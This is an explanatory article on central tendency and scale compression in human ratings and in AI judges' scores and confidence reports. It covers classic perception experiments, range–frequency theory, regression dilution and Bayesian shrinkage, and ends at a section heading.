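# Central Tendency and Scale Compression in Human Preference Ratings and AI Confidence Reports

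## What are central tendency and scale compression, and how can they be told apart?

People who rate things on a numerical scale often score the worst items too high and the best items too low. For example, a rater might give items worth 0 an average of 0.8 and items worth 5 an average of 4.2. *Scale compression* is the general name for ratings that cover less of the scale than the items' *latent quality*, the underlying value that ratings should report. One possible cause is the *central tendency effect*, or contraction bias, in which judgments shift toward the centre of the range of items that a judge has encountered or expects. Hollingworth described it in 1910 in experiments on judging size, and psychologists have since found it in judgments of line length, time intervals, sweetness and colour. Other causes produce similar-looking ratings but need different remedies.

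A straight line describes the rater above:

rating = c + s × quality + noise

The noise averages out to zero over many ratings. The *compression slope* s is the change in the average rating per unit of latent quality, (4.2 − 0.8) / 5 = 0.68, and a slope below 1 means compression. The constant c is 0.8, the average rating of an item with latent quality 0. Setting the average rating equal to latent quality gives the one point where they match, c / (1 − s) = 0.8 / 0.32 = 2.5. Every other item's average rating is 32% closer to 2.5 than its latent quality is, so an item of quality 4 averages 3.52 and an item of quality 1 averages 1.48.

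Aston, Negen and colleagues (2021), in *Central tendency biases must be accounted for*, fit the same line to perceptual judgments and derive it from a weighted average. The judge puts some weight w on the mean m of the items and the rest on an estimate of the item at hand:

rating = (1 − w) × quality + w × m + noise

The slope is then 1 − w, and the unmoved point is m. In one of their invented cases, the two weights are equal, and the judge estimates that a target at −40 is at about −19.5 and that a target at +40 is at about +21.

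The unmoved point is not enough to identify the cause, because a little leniency can move it a long way. If the rater with slope 0.68 also adds half a point to everything, c becomes 1.3 and the unmoved point rises from 2.5 to about 4.06, though the pull toward the centre has not changed. A similar problem arises in the model of how people reproduce time intervals in Thurley (2016), *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference*. One process measures the interval and another reproduces it, and the unmoved point falls on the mean of the items only if both run at the same rate. Raters also differ in both slope and c, which is why *The Interval Consensus Model* gives each person a separate shift and scaling factor.

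The line is only a summary, and real response curves can bend. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) simulates a judge on a 1–5 scale with a linear coefficient of 0.85, which alone would compress the spread, and adds an S-shaped term that is steepest in the middle. The full formula gives about −0.03 for an item worth 1 and 4.13 for an item worth 5. The average slope between those points is about 1.04, so the judge does not compress the range overall, although it still scores the best items almost a point too low.

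### Ratings in AI systems

Developers of language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to write text in reply) rely on ratings at several stages. Human raters often use a Likert scale, a set of ordered categories such as five degrees of agreement, numbered 1 to 5. Arithmetic on these numbers may not be justified. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* objects that nobody has shown that the step from "neither" to "agree" equals the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Computing a compression slope from Likert ratings assumes that these steps are equal.

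In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs and train a second model, the *reward model*, to score outputs as those people would. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. The feedback can take the form of *absolute ratings*, a score for each output on its own, or *pairwise comparisons*, a choice of the better of two. For comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which ties each choice to a pair of hidden scores r:

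P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The odds depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. AI judges can also rate images. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), they scored patients' drawings of clocks from 0 to 5. *Verbalized confidence* is a certainty value that a language model writes as part of its answer, usually a number from 0 to 100. For these values, the chance that the answer is correct takes the place of latent quality.

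### Five ways for ratings to bunch together

In the strict sense, the central tendency effect is a pull toward the mean of the items. *History bias and its perturbation of the stimulus representation* defines it as a regression of estimates toward the mean of the stimuli already presented. Those stimuli can include ones encountered well before the experiment. Martynov (2020), in *Human biases in body measurement estimation*, reports that crowd workers who guessed people's height and weight from images leaned toward what was typical where they lived, and toward their own height and weight, rather than toward the same value for everyone. On a Bayesian account, such a pull can be a sensible use of past experience when the evidence about the current item is poor.

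A pull toward the midpoint of the scale is a different effect, though it is often also called central tendency. *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* uses "central tendency bias" for raters' reluctance to choose the ends of a scale, and *Evidence for response contraction bias in side-by-side matching tasks* (Fotios and Cheal, 2007) describes a bias toward the middle of the response range. For some people this pull is a *response style*, which *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* describes as a preference for certain categories regardless of the item's content. Others may leave a slider near where it started. *Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?* guarded against this by starting the cursor at the very top or bottom of the scale.

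Plain noise can produce a midpoint pull too. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, discuss a model by Costello and Watts in which people judge how likely an event is by recalling past cases, and misremember each case with probability d, turning a success into a failure or the reverse. The average estimate of a true probability P is then (1 − 2d)P + d. With d = 0.16 the slope is 0.68 and the unmoved point is 0.5. Stretched onto a 0–5 scale, that is exactly the rater from the opening example, and the mean of the other items appears nowhere in the calculation. (Zhu and colleagues prefer a Bayesian explanation, which predicts the same averages for simple events like these.)

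Ratings pile up at one end of a scale when many items lie at or beyond its limit. *Distorted correlations among censored data* gives the example of fifth-graders who get a perfect score on an easy mathematics problem. Some know only fifth-grade mathematics and others know sixth-grade mathematics, but their scores are the same. The slope of score against knowledge is close to zero at the ceiling but may be normal lower down, so a single straight line fitted through both regions shows compression everywhere. In *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes*, 28.8% of 4,059 mood ratings after class were at the maximum of a 1–7 scale. The fitted effect of mood before class was 0.28 in an ordinary multilevel model and 0.63 in a model that allows for the ceiling. Some of that increase may not be due to the ceiling, since the second model also handled repeated ratings by the same student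 differently.

Discretization is the use of only a few values on a scale that allows many. It looks like compression in a histogram but barely changes the slope. Someone who rounds scores on a 0–100 scale to the nearest ten gives 40 to an item worth 43 and 50 to an item worth 47. These errors cancel over many items, but the ratings lose resolution. Discretization can also occur together with a pile-up. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) collected verbalized confidence from six models, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, mostly high ones.

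Finally, the items may really be alike. If every answer in a batch deserves a rating between 3.8 and 4.4, ratings between 3.8 and 4.4 are correct and the slope is 1. A histogram of ratings therefore cannot establish compression or rule it out without an independent estimate of quality. *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* pools its ratings, finds them clustered at both ends of the scale, and concludes that central tendency bias is absent. This clustering is decent evidence against a reluctance to use the ends, but raters may still have pulled their ratings of individual items toward that of the average item.

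### Noisy labels and the ends of the scale

To estimate a slope, a researcher needs something to stand for true quality, usually a set of reference labels such as expert scores. Errors in those labels flatten the measured slope even when the rater has no bias whatever. Statisticians know this as attenuation or regression dilution, and *Reflection on modern methods* gives the formula for random errors unrelated to the true value:

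measured slope = true slope × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of label errors)

Take items worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in equal numbers, which have a variance of 2. Let each label be off by one point, up or down with equal chance, which adds an error variance of 1. Now bring in a perfect rater who scores every item at its exact worth. The items labelled 0 are all really worth 1, so the rater gives them 1. The items labelled 6 are all really worth 5, so the rater gives them 5. The fitted slope is 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, almost the same as for the biased rater at the start of this section, and all of the error is in the labels. (Random noise in the *ratings* does not have this effect, so long as it stays clear of the ends of the scale.)

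The same problem arises outside psychology. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity* warns that physiologists have treated a slope below 1 as a sign that the body offsets the energy it spends on activity, when errors in measuring that activity could produce such a slope even if the true slope is 1.

Repeated labels make it possible to correct for regression dilution. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023) compared repeat measurements in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeats agree perfectly and lower when random error is larger. It was 0.93 for body mass index but 0.29 for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Dividing a measured slope by the intraclass correlation undoes the dilution. In the example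 with five kinds of item, the correlation is 2/3, and dividing the measured slope of 0.67 by 2/3 gives a slope of 1.

This works only for random errors. If the labels are human ratings, the people who made them may also have compressed the scale, which biases the measured slope in the opposite direction. If a rater and the experts who made the labels both have a slope of 0.68, the measured slope, ignoring noise, is 1. Repeating the labels would not reveal this, because the experts would compress them in the same way each time.

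The ends of the scale set another trap. On a 0–5 scale, a wrong score for an item worth 0 can only be too high and a wrong score for an item worth 5 can only be too low. So errors at the ends point inward whatever their source, as they must for AI judges scoring the best and worst clock drawings. Imagine a very erratic rater who is right 20% of the time, two points too high 40% of the time and two points too low 40% of the time, with any score beyond the scale cut back to 0 or 5. The average ratings come out very close to those of a steady rater with slope 0.68:

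| True quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pull, slope 0.68 | 0.8 | 1.48 | 2.16 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 4.2 |
| Erratic, no preferred direction | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

A line through the erratic rater's averages has a slope of 0.70. The two raters' averages differ by at most 0.16 of a point, which a small study would not detect. Repeated ratings of the same item make the raters easy to tell apart. If an item is worth 0, the erratic rater scores it 0 six times in ten and 2 otherwise, while the steady rater consistently scores it near 0.8.

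The effect of scoring near the end of a scale can also be mistaken for something else. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that, across 160 combinations of model and task, downward shifts in AI judges' scores were larger for judges that already scored near the top of a 5-point scale. After adjustment for model and category, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether this relationship held (0.297, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.647).

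### Changing the items, changing the scale

In the opening example the items run evenly from 0 to 5 and so does the scale. The mean of the items and the midpoint of the scale are both 2.5, and no analysis of that one set of ratings, however clever, can say which of them did the pulling. Someone has to move one and hold the other still. The causes then predict different things:

| Cause | Slope | Better items, same scale | Same items, scale extended upward |
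|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the items' mean | Below 1 | A given item's rating rises | No change |
| Pull toward the midpoint | Below 1 | A given item's rating stays the same | Ratings rise toward the new midpoint |
| Pile-up at the top | Near 0 at the top only | The pile grows | The pile spreads out |
| Discretization | About 1 | The same few values recur | A new set of favourite values |
| Items really alike | 1 | Ratings follow the items | No change |

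Suppose the mean quality of the items rises from 2.5 to 3.5. If a rater gives that mean a weight of 0.32, the rating of an item of quality 3 rises from 2.84 to 3.16. If the rater gives the same weight to the scale's midpoint instead, the rating stays at 2.84.

Human listeners can also do the opposite of contraction and stretch their ratings to fill the scale. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, took speech samples from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesizers, that listeners had already rated together, and had new listeners rate only the better ones on a 5-point scale. In the test with just the top 11, the lowest-ranked system scored 1.28 points below its original score. Nobody had given those 11 a rating of 1 in the full test, but many listeners did once the weaker systems were removed. The listeners were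 different people, so the narrower set may not explain the whole drop. Because of this stretching, a study that changes the items may measure only the net effect of two opposing biases.

The judge's task also matters. In *Stimulus Distribution Shapes Color and Vibrotactile Perception*, Aizenman, Gaff and Voudouris (2025) kept two reference hues fixed, one yellowish green and one bluish green, and shifted the set of hues that participants had to match to one or the other. The boundary between the two answers moved part of the way toward the mean of the new set, which the researchers count as central tendency. But when the boundary follows the set toward blue, some hues that used to match the bluish reference now match the yellowish one. The judgement of each of these hues has moved away from the rest of the set, as with the speech systems, whereas a weighted average with the set's mean would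 predict a move toward it. Martynov's crowd workers raise another problem, because a centre learned over a lifetime at home may not shift during an hour of unusual items.

Changing the scale can show whether ratings are pulled toward its midpoint or toward the mean of the items. If a 0–5 scale grows to 0–10 and each point keeps its meaning, a weight of 0.32 on the midpoint raises the rating of an item worth 0 from 0.8 to 1.6, and that of an item worth 5 from 4.2 to 5.0. A weight on the items' mean leaves both ratings unchanged. However, raters do not always keep the meaning of the points fixed. In a well-known experiment, one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the 1–10 response scale, which people confused with the range of numbers to compare against. Language models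 can fail to adjust in a different way. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the confidence scale from 0 to 60, the models' reports stayed clustered near the top.

Converting between scales can also create compression that doesn't come from respondents' bias. *Effects of Scale, Question Location, Order of Response Alternatives, and Season* converts 5-point and 11-point ratings of noise annoyance to a common range from 0 to 100, so the lowest of the five categories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. The paper acknowledges that respondents might instead treat each label as the middle of a category that covers an equal share of the scale. The five categories would then be 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the slope of these values against those from the first conversion would be 0.8.

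Repeated ratings need care when the rater is a language model. Zhang and colleagues, and Dai and Wang, ran their models at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output. At that setting, a model asked the same question twice mostly returns the same number, so its ratings would appear to have no noise. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the items gives a better idea of how much the score would vary.

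## What have experiments on perception found?

The oldest findings concern time. The German physiologist Karl von Vierordt discovered what psychologists now call Vierordt's law in experiments on reproducing time intervals, published in a book in 1868. As Mamassian's *Bayesian Accounts of the Central Tendency of Judgment* describes it, the short intervals in a series seem longer than they are, and the long ones seem shorter. Thurley also notes that this effect is stronger in sessions with longer intervals. On average, people judge some interval in between correctly. Early researchers called it the indifference point, and it is the unmoved point of a line fitted to the judgments, where the judged length equals the true one.

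Many of those researchers thought the indifference point was a fixed property of human beings and tried to connect it with the swing of the leg, breathing and the pulse. When longer intervals turned out to have their own indifference point, they proposed that such points recur at multiples of the lowest one. Hollingworth had a simpler explanation, that the point lies near the middle of whatever series the experimenter uses. Hollingworth had found this for arm movements in 1909, when people made the same movement too long, too short or about right depending on the other movements in the set. But someone who reproduces a movement may fall back on motor habit, so the next experiments only asked people to choose.

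### Hollingworth's squares

*Experimental Studies in Judgment* (Hollingworth, 1913) reprints the 1910 paper on these experiments. Thirty light grey squares, with sides from 2.5 to 50 cm, hung on a dark grey wall. The observers, psychology students at Barnard College, saw a test square for five seconds, looked at a dark screen for five seconds, and then had five seconds to pick the matching square on the wall. In one experiment, ten observers began with test squares of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 cm. After three trials with each, Hollingworth dropped the smallest square and added the next larger one, repeating this until the set ran from 20 to 40 cm. The squares on the wall never changed, so a pull toward the middle of the available answers can't explain why the choices shifted.

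The 11 cm square belonged to five of these sets. On average, observers judged it 0.31 cm too large when it was the largest of its set, 0.42 cm too large when it was in the middle, and 1.31 cm too large when it was the smallest. They judged the 7 cm square 0.21 cm too small when it was the largest and 0.31 cm too large when it was the smallest. Observers tended to overestimate squares in general, which partly hides the pattern, so Hollingworth used each square's error when it was in the middle of a set as its baseline.

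When the 11 cm square went from being the largest in its set to the smallest, the set's mean rose from 7.6 to 16.8 cm and the average choice rose by 1 cm. If judgments are a weighted average of the item's actual size and the set's mean, the weight on the mean is roughly 1 / 9.2, or 0.11, and the compression slope is about 0.89.

A weakness of this design is that the sets only moved upward, so every square was the largest early on and the smallest later. Observers who overestimated more and more as the session went on would have produced similar figures. In another experiment, with six observers, Hollingworth kept the small squares in the set while adding larger ones. The error for the 5 cm square rose from 0.08 to 1.08 cm, as the law predicts, but the error for the 30 cm square fell from 4.82 cm when it was new to 0.97 cm two sets later.

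This fall is evidence against a steady drift toward larger choices. It is also hard to reconcile with Hollingworth's own law, which implies that observers underestimate a square most when it is the largest in the set. Hollingworth attributed the fall to observers' growing familiarity with the small squares, but the mean of the set was rising throughout. The results for the small squares are better evidence.

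### The range shrinks on the side the observer controls

In *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment*, Stevens and Greenbaum (1966) had observers match one kind of stimulus to another and then swap the two. In one task, ten observers heard a noise and then kept a red light on for as long as the noise had seemed to last. In the reverse task, they saw the light and matched its duration with the noise. The durations to be matched ran from 0.3 to 5.0 seconds in both tasks, a 16.7-fold range. The observers' average settings ran from 0.34 to 4.09 seconds when they controlled the light, a twelvefold range, and from 0.33 to 3.00 seconds when they controlled the noise, a ninefold range.

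When observers matched the duration of lights to noises, and of noises to lights, they chose a narrower range than the one they were matching in both cases. A fixed difference between sight and hearing could not cause this. If the apparent duration of a light simply grew more slowly than that of a noise, observers would need a wider range of lights to match the noises and a narrower range of noises to match the lights. Stevens and Greenbaum call this narrowing the regression effect, and they also show it for loudness, brightness and vibration on a fingertip.

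Rating is also a form of matching, in which the observer chooses the numbers. When observers gave numbers to noises of different lengths, the numbers grew as duration to the power 0.87, so doubling the duration multiplied the number by about 1.83. When the experimenter called out numbers and observers produced the durations, the durations bunched together instead, and the exponent was 1.20. An experiment that collects only numbers therefore tends to understate how fast a sensation grows with the stimulus.

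The gap is large for some people. One observer's exponent for loudness was 0.4 when they answered with numbers and 0.9 when they answered with sounds. The geometric mean of the two is 0.6, which is also the standard value in engineering. Stevens and Greenbaum favour this kind of average but doubt that the errors of two such different tasks always cancel exactly.

They point out that two imperfectly correlated variables always give two different regression lines. This explains little by itself, because random errors in setting a light or choosing a number cancel out over many trials. Something must also shift the settings toward the middle of the range, and they suggest causes including equipment with too narrow a range, reluctance to make a noise unpleasantly loud, and caution in some observers. Difficulty also matters. The effect was somewhat smaller in an experiment that let observers see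 the light and hear the noise whenever they liked than in one that made them wait more than eight seconds between the two.

A pull toward the average of earlier items can't fully explain the regression effect either. The effect appeared in the group results of an experiment in which each observer made just one match and so had no earlier items to average.

### Poulton's catalogue of biases

The British psychologist E. C. Poulton sorted distortions like these into a catalogue, in a 1979 review, *Models for Biases in Judging Sensory Magnitude*, and a 1989 book, *Bias in Quantifying Judgments*. Its main entries are:

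| Bias | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Contraction | Keeps answers too close to the middle |
| Range equalizing | Spreads answers over the whole scale, however narrow the range of items |
| Centering | Puts the middle of the scale at the middle of the items |
| Spacing and frequency | Answers as if the items were evenly spaced and equally common |
| Logarithmic | Takes bigger steps once the numbers gain a digit, as in 8, 9, 10, 20, 30 |
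| Transfer | Carries over habits from earlier items or tasks |

Poulton uses "contraction bias" for both a pull toward the middle of the items and a pull toward the middle of the responses. Cooper and Yamagishi found that ratings of speech were stretched, an effect called range equalizing.

Contraction and range equalizing push the spread of ratings in opposite directions. Suppose that a rater uses a 0–5 scale for items that run from 2 to 3. If the rater only contracts, with a weight of 0.32 on the middle, the ratings run from 2.16 to 2.84. If the rater only equalizes, and does so fully, the worst item gets 0 and the best gets 5. A more realistic rater might do some of each, going a fifth of the way toward filling the scale and then contracting. For items that cover a range R centred on 2.5, the slope is

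slope = 0.68 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 5 / R)

| Items | 0 to 5 | 1.25 to 3.75 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.80 to 4.20 | 1.48 to 3.52 | 1.75 to 3.25 | 1.89 to 3.11 |
| Slope | 0.68 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The rater's habits are the same in every column. A researcher who used items from 1.75 to 3.25 would measure a slope of 1 and conclude that the rater was unbiased.

The numbers that an experimenter mentions can also shift people's answers. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, asked students how dark patterns of dots were compared with a standard pattern assigned the value 100. The instructions gave some students example answers up to 300 and others examples up to 900, and encouraged everyone to use any number they liked. Students whose examples went up to 900 gave much higher numbers for the same patterns.

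### Range–frequency theory

The American psychologist Allen Parducci explained several of these effects with a compromise between two habits. Raters tend to divide the range of the items into equal parts, one for each category, and they also tend to use every category equally often. *Range–frequency theory* turns this into a weighted average of an item's position in the range and its position in the ranking:

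rating = bottom + (top − bottom) × [a × range position + (1 − a) × rank position]

range position = (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

rank position = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

Ranks count up from the lowest item, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. With a = 1, only the two extreme items matter, and with a = 0, only the items' order matters.

For example, Mellers and Birnbaum gave each student eleven dot patterns. Six of them, with 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots, were the same for everyone. The other five had 14 to 23 dots for some students, which made the set mostly light, and 47 to 77 for others, which made it mostly dark. The number of dots in the shared patterns rises by a factor of about 1.5 each time, and these increases are treated here as equal steps in darkness.

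Take the pattern with 27 dots, which is two steps up out of five and so has a range position of 0.4 in either set. In the mostly light set it is the eighth lightest of eleven, and its rank position is 7/10. In the mostly dark set it is the third lightest, and its rank position is 2/10. With a = 0.5 and a 1–5 scale, the theory predicts a rating of 1 + 4 × 0.55 = 3.2 in the mostly light set and 1 + 4 × 0.30 = 2.2 in the mostly dark set. The same calculation for all six patterns gives:

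| Number of dots | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range position | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rank position, mostly light set | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Rank position, mostly dark set | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Predicted rating, mostly light set | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Predicted rating, mostly dark set | 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5 |

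The students' average ratings deviated in these two directions on both a 1–5 scale and a 1–100 scale. Poor memory is an unlikely cause, because each student had all eleven patterns on one sheet of paper.

The shift is in the opposite direction from contraction. Adding dark patterns raises the average darkness of the set, so a pull toward that average would raise the rating of the 27-dot pattern. Range–frequency theory predicts a lower rating because more patterns now rank above it.

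The theory also predicts compression in one part of the scale and expansion in another. If raters used range position alone, each step between neighbouring patterns would add 0.8 to the rating. In the mostly light set, the lower steps, where the patterns crowd together, add 1.2 and 1.0, but the three steps from 27 to 90 dots add only 0.6 each. A researcher who looked only at the patterns from 27 to 90 dots would find a compression slope of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, although nothing has pulled the ratings toward any centre.

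Comparing ratings from different sets can put items in the wrong order. In the table, the 27-dot pattern gets 3.2 in the mostly light set, while the darker 40-dot pattern gets 2.8 in the mostly dark one. Mellers and Birnbaum warn against such comparisons for magnitude estimates too, where people choose their own numbers.

Parducci reported in 1982 that the shift shrinks as categories are added and grows as distinct items are added, and Parducci and Wedell (1986) found both trends in *The Category Effect with Rating Scales*. A plausible reason is that raters want to give identical items identical ratings. If one of five different squares makes up half of all trials, a rater who wanted to use 100 categories equally often would have to spread that square over 50 of them, giving it a different rating almost every time. With many distinct items and few categories, the rater can use the categories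 equally often just by moving the boundaries between them.

More categories don't always solve the problem, however. On a 100-point scale, Parducci found only a small shift with five distinct items, but Mellers and Birnbaum found a large one with eleven dot patterns.

### Colours and vibrations

The study by Aizenman and colleagues, in which the boundary between two reference greens shifted with the set of hues, also tested touch. Participants felt a weak vibration on one index finger, a strong one on the other, and a third on the breastbone. They pressed a foot pedal to show which finger's vibration better matched the one on the breastbone. The finger vibrations stayed the same in all three blocks of trials, while the five breastbone intensities moved down or up as a set.

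The researchers measured the point of subjective equality, the stimulus for which the two answers are equally likely. They scored its shift on a scale where 0 meant it did not move and 1 meant it moved as far as the centre of the set. Their test statistics imply an average shift of about 0.53 for colour, with 19 participants, and about 0.73 for vibration, with 20. In the vibration task, some participants shifted completely and others not at all. A participant's shift in one task did not predict their shift in the other, but the sample was only about a third of the size needed to detect a small relationship.

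Aizenman and colleagues mention a Bayesian explanation for both results, but range–frequency theory can also account for them. With two possible answers and an evenly spaced set, dividing the range equally and using the answers equally often both put the boundary at the centre of the set, which would give a score of 1. The unchanging references would keep the score below 1. The procedure may have encouraged participants to divide the range this way. For about the first minute of each block, they were given only the two most extreme stimuli in that block's set, so they could have learned to assign one extreme to each reference before the main trials began.

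### Are context effects errors?

Psychologists have long disagreed about what to do with such effects. Stevens regarded them as a nuisance that distracted from the real laws of sensation. Poulton and Norman Anderson thought that experimenters could and should avoid them, though they recommended different procedures. Parducci and Birnbaum held that context effects follow laws and that a theory of judgment is incomplete without them.

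Part of the dispute is whether the other items change how something looks or only the number people give it. Mellers and Birnbaum tested this by asking students to judge the difference or the ratio in darkness between two patterns. If seeing many light patterns had made the 27-dot pattern look darker, the judgments of pairs should have changed to match. They did not, and the darkness values the researchers calculated from these judgments appeared to be the same whichever set the students had seen. So the context seems to have affected how students turned their impressions into ratings.

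But when students compared the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles, the range and spacing of the patterns did change the values that the researchers inferred. This makes some sense, because darkness and size share no unit, so a person has little to compare besides a pattern's place among the patterns and a circle's place among the circles.

These experiments suggest that people's ratings of items of one kind reflect a stable impression, which fits the view of Stevens and Poulton. But to recover that impression, a researcher has to know how the set of items shifted the ratings, as Parducci argued.

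*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) goes further and explains judgments without assuming that people keep any lasting impression of magnitude. It studies tasks in which people learn a label for each item in a set, such as a number for each of ten tones. People do surprisingly badly at this, even when they can easily tell neighbouring tones apart. For pitch, the limit is about 2.3 bits of information, equivalent to identifying about five tones without error. Spacing the tones more widely hardly helps. Performance was almost the same for tones between 363 and 652 Hz as for tones between 420 and 563 Hz.

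Answers in these tasks also lean toward the previous item and away from items further back. Stewart and colleagues propose that a person judges only the difference between the current item and the previous one, then adds it to the previous item's correct label, which the experimenter has just announced. Ward and Lockhead (1971) found evidence that such announcements strongly influence answers. When participants had to guess the labels of stimuli that the experimenters never presented, their guesses still leaned toward the last label announced as correct.

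People who rate things rarely learn a correct answer after each item, so the model doesn't apply directly to rating scales. If its central idea still holds there, raters have no undistorted score in mind for researchers to recover, and to compare raters fairly, researchers must give them the same mix of items and vary the order.

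## Why do judgments move toward the middle?

A common explanation of the central tendency effect is that it makes judgments more accurate. Someone who only glimpses an item can combine that glimpse with a general idea of what such items are like. This moves the estimate toward the average item, and the poorer the glimpse, the further the estimate should move. Other explanations attribute the effect to errors of memory or habits of responding.

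### Shrinkage under uncertainty

Suppose the true values of a set of items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The judge knows this distribution, which Bayesian statisticians call the *prior*. For an item with true value x, the judge receives a signal s, which equals x plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

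Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible x once the signal has arrived. It is proportional to the prior probability of x multiplied by the probability of receiving s if x is the true value:

exp(−(x − 40)² / (2 × 100)) × exp(−(s − x)² / (2 × 25))

The most probable x is the one that makes (x − 40)² / 100 + (s − x)² / 25 as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (x − 40) / 100 = (s − x) / 25, and solving for x gives a weighted average:

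estimate = λ × signal + (1 − λ) × prior mean

λ = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Here λ = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so a signal of 60 leads to an estimate of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56. Statisticians call this pull toward the mean *shrinkage*, and λ is also the compression slope. The same ratio appears in the formula for regression dilution, in which noisy labels flatten the researcher's line, but here the judge flattens the estimates on purpose.

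A judge who reported the signal unchanged would have a mean squared error of 25, the variance of the noise. The error of the shrunken estimate is 0.8 × noise − 0.2 × (x − 40), and its mean square is 0.64 × 25 + 0.04 × 100 = 16 + 4 = 20. Shrinking adds 4 to the mean squared error through bias but reduces the contribution of the noise from 25 to 16.

Shrinkage doesn't improve the estimate of every item. For an item worth 40, the mean squared error falls to 16. For an item worth 60, the average estimate is 4 too low and the mean squared error rises to 16 + 16 = 32. The error rises for any item more than 15 away from the mean, which is about 13% of the set. Anyone who mainly wants to know about the very best or worst items may therefore prefer a judge who doesn't shrink their estimates.

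The same formulas show what happens as the noise changes:

| SD of noise | λ | Average estimate of an item worth 60 | SD of repeated estimates | Mean squared error, shrunken | Mean squared error, raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.94 | 58.8 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 56 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 44 | 4 | 80 | 400 |

Repeated estimates of one item vary just as much when the noise SD is 20 as when it is 5, because the judge with the noisier signal gives it so little weight that the estimates stay close to 40. Consistent ratings are therefore poor evidence that a judge can tell the items apart.

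*Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* (Woodford, 2019) applies the same reasoning on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities such as distance, where people make larger errors for larger values. The average estimate is then proportional to x^β, where x is the true value and β is below 1.

Woodford argues that shrinkage affects judgments of value too. In a 1951 experiment, a participant could pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. The bet is fair when the prize is 10 cents, but the participant accepted it half the time only when the prize was about 10.7 cents. If people shrink both amounts toward a typical one, 10 cents seems less than twice as much as 5 cents, and a fair bet looks slightly bad. A single level of noise explained both the participant's caution and the randomness of the choices. Researchers have since offered Bayesian accounts of Likert answers and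 of some language models' judgments.

### Dots, display times and confidence

The Bayesian account needs an independent check on the noise, because almost any slope will fit if a researcher can choose the noise level after seeing the data. In *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues (2021) therefore varied the noise and asked people how sure they were.

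The researchers recruited 300 participants online and showed each of them 240 arrays of dots in six blocks. Each array stayed on screen for either 100 or 2000 milliseconds, in random order. Participants typed the number of dots they thought they had seen and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The average number of dots in a block was between 30 and 50, and individual arrays had up to 15 dots more or fewer than the block's average. The researchers told participants the average before each block.

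Estimates rose by much less than one dot for each dot added, and the same array received higher estimates in blocks with a higher average. When confidence was one standard deviation higher, the slope relating estimates to the actual number of dots was about 0.05 higher, and the block's average had less influence. Confidence and slope could be related for many reasons, but the researchers controlled the display times. The longer display made participants more confident, raised the slope and weakened the influence of the average. This is good evidence that a better look at the array reduces the pull toward the average.

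The results also confirmed two subtler predictions. Participants were less confident about larger arrays and compressed their estimates of them proportionally more. Their repeated estimates varied most at intermediate confidence, as in the table, where variation peaks when the noise equals the spread of the items.

Xiang and colleagues then reanalysed six older experiments on quantities including time, line length and the number of sounds. In all six, the slope rose with confidence. The influence of the average fell with confidence in only one experiment, and the researchers attributed the lack of this effect in the other five to how little the averages had varied.

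They describe their results as consistent with Bayesian models but "not necessarily uniquely explained by" them. This caution is justified, because a participant could produce a similar pattern without combining a signal with a prior in any single answer. For example, someone who counts perfectly but misses one brief display in five, and on those trials types the average that the researchers announced, would have a slope of 0.8 and lower confidence on the missed trials.

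### A pull without a stored average

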